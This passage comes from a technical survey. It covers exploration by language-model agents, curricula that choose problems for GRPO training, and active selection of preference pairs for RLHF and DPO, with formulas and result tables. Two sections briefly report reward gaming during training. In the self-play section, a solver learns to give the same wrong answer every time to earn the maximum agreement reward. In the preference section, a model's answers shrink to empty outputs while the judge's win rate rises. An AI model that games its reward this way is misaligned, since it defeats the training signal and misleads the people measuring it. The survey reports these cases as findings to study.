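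Models differ widely in how well they explore. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 100 steps to explore text-based environments without a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 90 per cent, GPT-4.1 found 49 per cent, and three small open models found between 22 and 31 per cent. A single small model then attempted tasks using each explorer's notes. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small open models slightly lowered it.

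Training a model to complete tasks can make it explore less. In the same study, reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks reduced one small model's coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. When Ye and colleagues mixed in rollouts that rewarded coverage, the model's task success rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent if it could explore before each task. Exploring first didn't help the model trained only on tasks, so the extra steps alone don't explain the last gain. The coverage reward requires a list of what there is to find, which is available in a simulator but not in a truly unfamiliar environment.

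Language models may also fail to explore even when their reasoning traces express an intention to do so. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, yet mostly picked candidates close to ones they had already tested. The strength of the intention expressed in a trace did not correlate with how unusual the chosen candidates were. The models also changed their beliefs too much after new results, so a failure to update prior beliefs doesn't explain the behaviour.

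Akke and colleagues attribute the models' reduced exploration to the record of earlier experiments in the prompt, because the models explored again when that record was removed. A tool that reported a statistical model's uncertainty helped only partly. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no set-up beat it on average. The test involves single-step choices, so poor planning over many steps can't explain a failure.

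Exploring different strategies instead of individual actions may help with longer tasks. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short strategy in plain language before it acts, and vary that strategy to explore. If the 20 choices in the chain followed from four strategic decisions with two options each, a random strategy would succeed in one of 16 rollouts on average, provided the model carried it out correctly. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues report that their method outperformed other exploration methods in coding, tool use and computer interfaces, and that the model learned tasks that were too hard for it before training.

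In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) use language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling. One model keeps a written summary of what is known and how uncertain that knowledge is, another draws a plausible environment from the summary, and a third acts as if that environment were the real one. In Wordle, for example, each draw is one possible target word. The system explored better than other language-model agents in Wordle and in a game of guessing a three-digit code, although none of its prompts included an instruction to explore.

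However, the written summary only approximates a posterior. In a bandit test, the model drawing the samples favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and its choices resembled Thompson sampling only after Arumugam and Griffiths increased the randomness of its output. On a three-state version of RiverSwim, the system failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary posterior sampling with o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model. It failed again on a longer river because the model could not plan well enough when the results of its actions were random.

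## Which problems should a language model practise on?

Many language models learn to solve maths and programming problems through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers a problem, a program checks the answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and training makes correct answers more likely. A query here is a request for several answers to one problem, and the checker is the oracle. Unlike a radiologist, the checker takes almost no time, but generating the answers takes a lot of computation. Anyone with 40,000 problems and a limited number of rollouts (generated answers) therefore has to choose which problems to use.

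### When every answer gets the same score

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of *G* answers to each problem and compares them with each other. An answer with reward *r*ᵢ gets the *advantage*

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.47, and each wrong answer gets −0.35. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, calls such a set of answers a *zero-variance group*.

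Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *G* answers are correct with probability *p*^*G* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that eight independent answers are all right or all wrong is 0.8 per cent at *p* = 0.5, but 66 per cent at *p* = 0.95 and 92 per cent at *p* = 0.01.

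Such problems are common. Koyluoglu tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 competition-style maths problems, with eight attempts at each. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34 per cent of the problems and solved all eight on 17 per cent. Choosing problems at random would therefore waste about half of the rollouts. Sampling more answers per problem reduces this waste only slowly. During training with random selection, 62 per cent of groups had zero variance when each group contained four answers, and 31 per cent still did when each contained 32.

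### Reward variance as an acquisition function

A reward that is either 0 or 1 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. This variance also determines how strongly a problem changes the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, show this by replacing the group's mean and standard deviation with their long-run values, *p* and √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and a wrong one has −*p*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Weighting the sizes of these advantages by how often each occurs gives an average of

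2*p*(1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and each answer is scored 0 or 1, the average absolute advantage in GRPO is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 1 at *p* = 0.5, 0.44 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.20 at *p* = 0.01. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, so problems near *p* = 0.5 tend to produce the largest updates. A program can therefore use *p*(1 − *p*) as an acquisition function, choosing the problems with the highest values. Ranking problems by its square root, the *reward spread*, or by how close *p* is to 0.5 gives the same order.

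The rule resembles uncertainty sampling, but the randomness in GRPO is in the model's own answers, rather than in the label as with a blurred scan, so training can make correct answers more likely. The rule can still select a poor problem, such as a yes-or-no question that the model answers by guessing. Such a question has the maximum variance, but GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before the lucky guesses.

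To use the rule, a program has to estimate *p* before it generates any answers, and *p* changes as the model trains. Choosing problems is therefore a bandit problem in which each arm's expected reward changes over time.

### A curriculum with nine bins

Koyluoglu's method, the *Thompson-sampled curriculum*, starts by having the untrained model answer every problem eight times. It sorts the problems into nine bins, from those with no correct answers to those with eight. For each bin it keeps a normal distribution, with mean *m* and variance *v*, as its belief about the reward spread that the bin's problems currently produce. Every bin starts with *m* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.01. Each training step then works as follows:

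1. For each place in the batch, draw one value from every bin's belief and pick a random problem from the bin with the highest draw.
2. Generate answers to the chosen problems, score them and update the model with GRPO.
3. Move the belief of each bin that was used towards the spread *z* that its group produced.
4. Add 0.00001 to the variance of every unused bin, up to the starting value of 0.01.

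In step 3, the program first adds the same small amount to *v*, then calculates

*g* = *v* / (*v* + 0.0356)

*m* ← *m* + *g*(*z* − *m*)

*v* ← (1 − *g*)*v*

where 0.0356 is the measured noise variance of a single group's spread. If a bin's first group has three correct answers out of eight, its spread is √(3 × 5)/8, or 0.48. Since *g* is about 0.22, the mean rises from 0.30 to 0.34. If all eight answers are wrong, the mean falls to 0.23.

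Step 4 gives a neglected bin another chance, because the model may have started to solve problems that were once too hard. The variance grows slowly, by at most 0.0025 over 250 steps, which is a quarter of its starting value. In 500-step runs, 89 per cent of the choices went to the bins with three, four or five correct answers, which held 18 per cent of the problems. The two end bins held half of the problems and received 0.3 per cent of the choices.

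### How much the curriculum helped

Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B with the curriculum and with uniform random sampling in ten batch configurations, which differed in the number of problems per step and answers per problem. He tuned the learning rate separately for each method and configuration and ran every setting twice, for 168 runs in all. Before training, the model got 37.5 per cent of answers right on 500 held-out problems. The best configuration reached 41.6 per cent with random sampling and 42.9 per cent with the curriculum, so the gain from training was about 32 per cent larger with the curriculum.

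That compares the best of ten configurations for each method. The curriculum led by 0.64 percentage points on average but trailed in three configurations, all with only four problems per step. Single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a 1.3-point gap between two pairs of runs is weak evidence by itself. The four configurations with 128 rollouts per step are more convincing, because the curriculum led in all of them, by 1.17 points on average. Random sampling was better for small budgets, reaching 40.5 per cent with 4,000 rollouts, while the curriculum needed 8,000.

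Koyluoglu also compared several ways of choosing problems in one configuration, with eight problems per step and eight answers each:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rollouts during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.2 | 16,000 |
| Dropping problems with zero or eight correct answers before training | 41.2 | 16,000 |
| Fixed weights that favour hard but solvable problems | 41.6 | 16,000 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3 | 16,000 |
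| DAPO | 42.5 | 34,280 |

With *dynamic sampling*, DAPO generates answers first, discards the zero-variance groups and keeps generating until the batch is full. DAPO matched the curriculum but needed about twice as many rollouts. The two methods that select once before training achieved half to two thirds of the curriculum's gain.

These rollout counts exclude the initial pass that fills the bins, which took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as the training run itself. DAPO doesn't need this pass. The curriculum saves about 18,000 rollouts per run compared with DAPO, so a team would have to train about 17 times from the same model and problems to save as many rollouts as the pass used. Koyluoglu suggests filling the bins with less compute, for example by sampling fewer answers per problem or using a model that predicts difficulty from the text.

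It is also unclear why the curriculum works. Across the ten configurations, its accuracy gain did not correlate with the share of zero-variance groups it removed, which counts against the obvious explanation that it wastes fewer rollouts. The gain was larger when each step mixed several levels of difficulty, but when Koyluoglu forced more variety into one of the weak configurations, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, not the 2.0 expected from this pattern. The gain also depended on the training set-up. All runs trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and doubling its rank cut the gain in one configuration from 2.0 points to 0.5.

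The curriculum mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. Averaged over the ten configurations, the model solved 15.1 per cent of the held-out problems on all 16 attempts after training with the curriculum, compared with 14.2 per cent after random sampling. It solved 75.0 per cent on at least one attempt with the curriculum and 75.5 per cent with random sampling, a difference within the noise.

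On a programming task, random sampling raised accuracy from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent and the curriculum raised it to 71.9. For an agent that writes financial research reports, the curriculum instead reached a similar final score to random sampling with 45 per cent of the rollouts, and training with the curriculum for longer didn't raise the score. Each method was run only once on this task. The agent's reward was the share of a rubric's criteria that a report met. Reports almost never got exactly equal scores, so only about 1 per cent of groups had zero variance.

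### What counts as an arm

Koyluoglu treats a difficulty bin as an arm, while Chen and colleagues use a category, such as a difficulty level or type of puzzle. MoPPS, from *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), treats every problem as a separate arm. GPS, from *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also scores problems individually, but uses one small model for all the predictions. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) arranges the problems in a tree of related groups.

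| Method | Arm | What it predicts | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | Category | Average size of the advantages | At random, favouring high values |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | Difficulty bin | Reward spread | Highest draw |
| MoPPS | Single problem | Success rate | Draws closest to 0.5 |
| GPS | Single problem, with a shared model | Success rate | Predictions close to 0.5, plus diversity |
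| Manifold Bandits | Branch of a tree, down to a single problem | Reward variance | Highest draw at each fork |

Tracking results by category provides evidence quickly because every problem in the category counts, but a category may mix easy and hard problems. Self-Evolving Curriculum keeps a running average for each category, with more weight on recent results. Chen and colleagues compared it with random order on nine tests, and it did better on eight with a model of 3 billion parameters and on six with one of 7 billion. Its largest relative gain was 33 per cent on the 2024 AIME exam, where accuracy rose from 7.5 to 10 per cent. The exam has 30 problems, so the gain was less than one extra problem solved. Presenting problems from easiest to hardest was often worse than random order. On the hardest version of a number puzzle, the smaller model's accuracy was 32 per cent with easiest-to-hardest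 order and 48 per cent with random order.

MoPPS keeps a beta distribution for each problem's success rate and gives old results less weight. Suppose it starts from Beta(1, 1) and the model solves a problem twice in eight attempts. The distribution becomes Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.30. If the model later solves the problem six times in eight, counting all results equally would give a mean of 0.50. Halving the weight of the older results gives Beta(8, 6), with a mean of 0.57, which is closer to what the model can do now. Before each training step, MoPPS draws one success rate from each candidate problem's distribution and selects the problems whose draws are nearest to 0.5.

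In Qu and colleagues' main maths test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.6 across five benchmarks when trained with random sampling and 51.8 with MoPPS. Each method used 737,000 rollouts. Dynamic sampling scored 52.0 but used 2.9 million rollouts. Part of MoPPS's lead over random sampling arose because the randomly sampled run got worse during training.

An estimate for a single problem improves only when that problem comes up again. In Koyluoglu's runs, the average problem came up at most 0.21 times, so MoPPS would have had almost nothing to learn from. GPS avoids this by training a small predictor on the results for all problems, so it can estimate the success rate of a problem the model has never tried. GPS also prefers problems that differ from each other and from the previous batch, and performance dropped substantially without this preference.

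Qu and colleagues tested both methods on a collection of about 40,000 problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, random sampling averaged 54.9, MoPPS 55.4 and GPS 56.5. Dynamic sampling also scored 56.5, but took 30 hours, compared with 16 for GPS. MoPPS beat random sampling by much less than in the earlier test, as one would expect if few problems come up more than once.

McKenzie and colleagues build their tree from the language model's own internal representations, so problems with similar representations share a branch. To fill each place in the batch, the program starts at the root and uses Thompson sampling to choose a branch at every fork until it reaches a problem. It then uses the result to update its estimates for that problem and the branches above it. Reward variance tended to be similar within a branch, even when the program hadn't used the tree to choose problems.

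Even so, no method was best on every benchmark. The tree method did well on science questions but worse than some alternatives on several English maths tests, although its reward variance in training was about as high as that of a method without the tree. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model learned skills that the benchmarks barely measure. They may be right, but the results would look the same if the extra variety hadn't helped. Either way, a model can learn different things from two sets of problems with equal reward variance.

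### Current difficulty or learning progress?

Difficulty may matter less than these methods assume. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem and tested them on many. The problem's difficulty made little difference to the results unless the initial success rate was below 0.05, in which case test accuracy dropped sharply. Hu and colleagues conclude that simple selection is enough when the base model is good and the problems are moderately hard. Training on one problem for hundreds of rounds is unusual, but the result fits Koyluoglu's finding that dropping only the hopeless and mastered problems gives about half of the gain.

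A training method could instead choose problems by learning progress, as in the exploration methods above, measured here by how fast the model's success rate is changing. Suppose the success rate has been stuck at 0.5 on problem A but has just risen from 0.02 to 0.10 on problem B. The variance is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B, so a difficulty rule picks A, although the model is improving only on B. Using the absolute size of the change also brings back problems that the model is forgetting, because their success rates are falling.

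The drawback is noise. With eight answers at each of two times, the measured change for B has a standard error of 0.12, larger than the true change of 0.08. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 270 answers each time. A program could pool results across a bin, but it would then miss progress on individual problems.

The Koyluoglu runs show that a large reward spread doesn't guarantee fast progress. The spread in the two most-used bins stayed at about 0.40 for 500 steps, while the success rate on problems that the untrained model had solved four times out of eight rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Koyluoglu didn't test a pure progress rule. The closest comparison was with SPaCe, a bandit method that prioritises groups of problems with low rewards and penalises groups that have stopped improving. More than half of the problems it chose were ones the untrained model had never solved,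 yet its accuracy was 40.7 per cent, against 41.0 for the Thompson-sampled curriculum on the same groups, a difference too small to show which target is better.

Neither target can be measured beforehand if the correct answers are unknown, as with medical questions that need an expert. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, have the model reason through each question once and measure how far its internal state moves from start to end. They pick questions that have large shifts and differ from those already picked, then obtain answers only for those. With very small budgets, this method beat other selection methods that need neither answers nor training. The link between a large internal shift and a useful problem is empirical, though, and Wu and colleagues offer their theory only as motivation.

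### Models that write their own problems

A model can also write its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model is both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. As solver, it has to work out the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself.

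The proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but it favours harder problems than *p*(1 − *p*) does. With *n* attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26 per cent.

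Zhao and colleagues report that training on these programming tasks also raised the maths scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, by an average of 15.2 points. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the base model had already learned from human text and code.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, don't use an interpreter. A challenger writes problems, a solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If that answer has a share *s* of the votes, the challenger's reward is

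1 − 2|*s* − ½|

The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general benchmarks had risen by 3.8 points. But the reward depends on agreement rather than correctness, so a badly worded problem with two defensible readings can split the votes evenly and earn the full reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related objection about models that learn to use tools. It argues that the score measures only how uncertain the solver is, and not whether solving the problem would improve its use of tools.

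Training on self-written problems often becomes unstable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training a model to predict the output of programs it had written. A filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, even when the model's predictions were rewarded only for agreeing with each other. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent in all four set-ups, including those that rewarded predictions for matching the interpreter's output.

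There were two separate causes. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs with more than one possible output, such as ones that depend on the order in which Python lists a set. A reward based on just one of those outputs is uninformative. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it also learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. This happened even in an artificial language where every program has exactly one output.

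The damage may not show up in test accuracy at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 5 per cent of the programs that should have failed the filter, the gap in training between the solver's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on separate test problems held up. Their filter relies on running the programs. Problems in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so systems like R-Zero are harder to protect.

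Self-written problems can also become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways this happens. A challenger may write problems that look varied but need the same few reasoning skills, which comparing their wording doesn't detect. It may also return to old types of problem after a few rounds, which a check for diversity within a batch doesn't detect.

### Problems the model never solves

If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, as always happens when *p* = 0, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, however the program selected the problem. Many problems in the never-solved bin may have a small positive success rate, but with *p* = 0.01 and eight answers per group, only about 8 per cent of groups contain a correct one. The proposer in Absolute Zero doesn't solve this problem either, because it receives no reward for problems the solver always fails.

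Practising on other problems can make a hard one solvable. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20 per cent of the queries went from zero to non-zero variance during training. In his own experiments, models trained with either method solved about 36 of the 500 held-out problems that the untrained model had never solved in 16 attempts. But two runs of the same setting differed by about 32 such problems, so most of these new solutions were probably luck.

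A more direct remedy is to change the reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gave partial credit for each proof obligation that an answer met. The share of answers that passed the full check rose from 3.1 per cent before training to 68.8 per cent after it. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) divides a hard problem into a series of smaller ones and gives credit only up to the first mistake. A model that gets the first, second and fourth parts right earns credit for only the first two, so it cannot collect rewards for later parts without solving the earlier ones.

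Partial credit also reduces the differences between problems that a selection rule can use. Koyluoglu modelled a rubric of ten criteria, where even a hopeless answer has a 15 per cent chance of meeting each one. Zero-variance groups almost disappeared, but the reward spread became nearly the same for every problem, with its variation across problems, relative to the average, falling from 0.67 to 0.13.

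## Does active selection help with preference and synthetic data?

A program can check a maths answer, but not whether a summary is clear or advice is tactful. For tasks like summarising and giving advice, developers train language models on preferences. A person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each query is one comparison. If people do the judging, labels are the main expense, as they were for the hospital.

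Most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which every answer has a hidden reward *r* and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It defines the reward of answer *y* as β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), where π(*y*) is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π_ref(*y*) is its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant. Training then widens the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers.

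### Bandits that only see who won

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) defines a *duelling bandit* problem as one in which the player picks two of *K* arms in each round and learns only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys algorithms for this setting, where comparisons replace the numerical rewards of ordinary bandits. In preference training, the prompt is the context and the possible answers are the arms.

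Regret now depends on how far both chosen answers fall short of the best one. A player who compares the best answer with itself has no regret but learns nothing, because either copy is equally likely to win. Algorithms that minimise regret therefore end up comparing good answers with each other, and such pairs may not be useful for training.

### Rules for choosing a pair

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. To choose which clips to compare, they sampled many pairs, had an ensemble of reward models predict the winner of each, and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse on some tasks.

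Other methods use optimism. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate a bonus for each pair of answers:

*b* = *c* √(ψᵀ *V*⁻¹ ψ)

Here ψ is the difference between the two answers' feature lists, *V* is a matrix that accumulates these differences over all earlier comparisons, and *c* scales the bonus. If *V* starts at 1 in some direction and 99 comparisons each add 1 to it, the bonus in that direction falls to a tenth of its original size.

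Zhang and colleagues add the bonus to the DPO objective, so it affects which answers the model learns to write. In their practical version, the bonus mainly helps answers that training has made less likely based on little evidence. A bonus of 1 nearly doubles the push to make an answer more likely if its DPO reward has fallen to −2, but weakens that push by about a fifth if the reward is 0.

A third approach comes from the statistics of experimental design. *D-optimal* design chooses comparisons that shrink the volume of the confidence region for the reward model's parameters, and *G-optimal* design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's reward gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both consider only how wide a confidence interval is, and not where it lies. If the whole interval is above zero, the program already knows which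 answer is better. Their greedy rule therefore chooses the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

This is level-set estimation with a threshold of zero. In their example, all *d* independent gaps equal 1 except one, which equals a small ε. A G-optimal method needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². For *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

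These rules can disagree about the same predictions. Suppose a reward model gives the following estimates for three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 43 to 67% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 62 to 99% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 95 to 99% |

Rules based on disagreement and on G-optimal design both pick pair 2, which has the widest range of predictions. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 1, the only one where the better answer is still unknown. A rule based on the largest plausible gap picks pair 3, although that pair's label is almost certain in advance.

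### Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each batch of 64 prompts, the program did the following:

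1. Write 16 answers to each prompt with the current language model.
2. Predict the winner of every possible pair with an ensemble of 100 small networks, which share the reward model's main network.
3. Ask the simulator about the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble.
4. Update the reward model, the ensemble and the language model.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling that pair would teach the model nothing about sentiment. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral."

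With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, but only part of that tenfold saving comes from choosing which pairs to label. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original model before training, whereas the new method updates the model after every batch. The new method also adds a small constant to each training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. A fairer control is the online version that uses the same constant but picks two of the 16 answers at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing pairs by disagreement did better still.

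Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. This projection assumes that their fitted curve for offline RLHF still holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) isolates the effect of selection more cleanly. Its program chooses which prompts to send for labelling by an oracle, which is another reward model. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. If the votes are split, the program picks a pair of answers and requests a label from the oracle. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's, so that it doesn't learn from its own labels.

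As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random. With a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher win rate than random choice for the same number of labels in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight.

Singhal and colleagues also tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate judge compares answers and the score corrects for length. With their method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.3 per cent after 31,500 real labels, compared with 12.9 per cent for ordinary online DPO after 64,000. The closest earlier method, from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), picks one answer by Thompson sampling and a second whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. It scored 14.2 per cent with 45,300 labels. On two other models, the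 two methods scored about the same, but Singhal and colleagues' method used 33 per cent fewer labels on the 8-billion-parameter model and 40 per cent fewer on the 1-billion-parameter model.

### When random pairs did as well or better

Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO to train four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included a small, rather weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5.

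The active method first selects the prompts for which the language model's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs among them with the largest gap in DPO reward. The random method draws pairs uniformly with the same labelling budget.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, sometimes by a lot. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its untrained version in 85 per cent of comparisons after training on randomly selected data, and in 66 per cent after training on actively selected data.

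Active selection also took 181 seconds per round to choose pairs and update the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. That would be a serious drawback with an automatic judge, but less so with human judges. If each round labels 64 pairs, the extra computation adds under three seconds per label, less time than a person needs to read two answers.

The win rates can be misleading too, because the judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the results. In one run with the safety judge, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, while its win rate rose above 70 per cent. Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect this kind of collapse.

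Active selection seemed to prevent collapse in some cases, but the evidence is weak. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, benchmark accuracy barely changed with active selection, while under random selection it fell by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. But each average covers only three runs, and the spread of the Beaver results is about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points on average with either method, and in another setting only the active method collapsed.

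### Why the results conflict

These studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| Study | Largest model | How it chooses | Success measured by | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 9 billion | Disagreement about a pair | The labelling judge | Better |
| Singhal and colleagues | 8 billion | Disagreement about a prompt, then about a pair | The labelling judge and a separate one | Better |
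| Oh and colleagues | 7 billion | Answer entropy, then reward gap | The labelling judge and benchmarks | No consistent gain |

The uncertainty estimate is a more plausible explanation than model size, since the largest models are similar in size. The entropy of a language model's answers measures how varied they are, not uncertainty about which answer people prefer. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy even if the reward model can rank the poems perfectly. The reward gap that Oh and colleagues use doesn't measure uncertainty either. It is also uninformative at first, because the model starts out identical to its frozen copy, so every DPO reward is zero. Their results are stronger evidence against this rule than against active selection in general, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge testing only one active method.

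A better uncertainty estimate isn't enough, though. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used the same kind of ensemble to compare several selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, a rule chose two, and a language model judged them. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each finished dataset with DPO, and trained a separate reward model on it:

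| Rule | Average gain on four benchmarks (points) | Gain of the reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Highest draw against lowest draw | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the ensemble and picks the best answer under each. It found good answers, as a duelling-bandit algorithm should, but two good answers gave DPO too little contrast to learn from. Rules that chose pairs with a large gap between the answers worked much better, and with 5,000 to 10,000 labels they beat random selection with 60,000.

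The last row shows that DPO didn't need an uncertainty estimate to benefit from large gaps. The rule in that row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no labels. But it produced a poor reward model, and it did much worse than the other large-gap rules when training used either of two alternatives to DPO.

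Uncertain pairs may therefore be useful for training a reward model but poor for training a language model. Melikidze and colleagues' DPO test used the same pairs for both purposes. Asghari and colleagues partly separate the two by collecting a preference label for the most uncertain pair, but also training the language model on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This could explain why choosing by disagreement worked for them. However, the most uncertain pairs improved Melikidze and colleagues' reward model by only 1.9 points more than random pairs, which is within the noise.

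Singhal and colleagues' method also fits this explanation because it adds pairs that the ensemble can rank confidently. It also discards pairs whose predicted result is close to 50/50, such as pair 1 above, which Zhao and Jun's rule would choose. Removing this filter made only a small difference. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they leave open how much that improves the language model trained with it.

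To settle the question, researchers would need to hold the starting model, prompts, candidate answers and labelling budget fixed. They could then compare random pairs, uncertain pairs, large-gap pairs and those chosen by the rule from Oh and colleagues. For each method, they should train one model directly on the labelled pairs and another on pairs chosen by a reward model trained on those labels. A judge that took no part in the labelling should score the answers, benchmarks should check for collapse, and each method should be run far more than three times. I expect selecting pairs by disagreement to help mostly when the reward model chooses the final training pairs.

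The labels should also come from people. All four studies used automatic judges, and Singhal and colleagues' oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas human annotators sometimes change their answers. Annotators also differ in expertise, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose both the comparison and the annotator.

### A teacher that writes what the student needs

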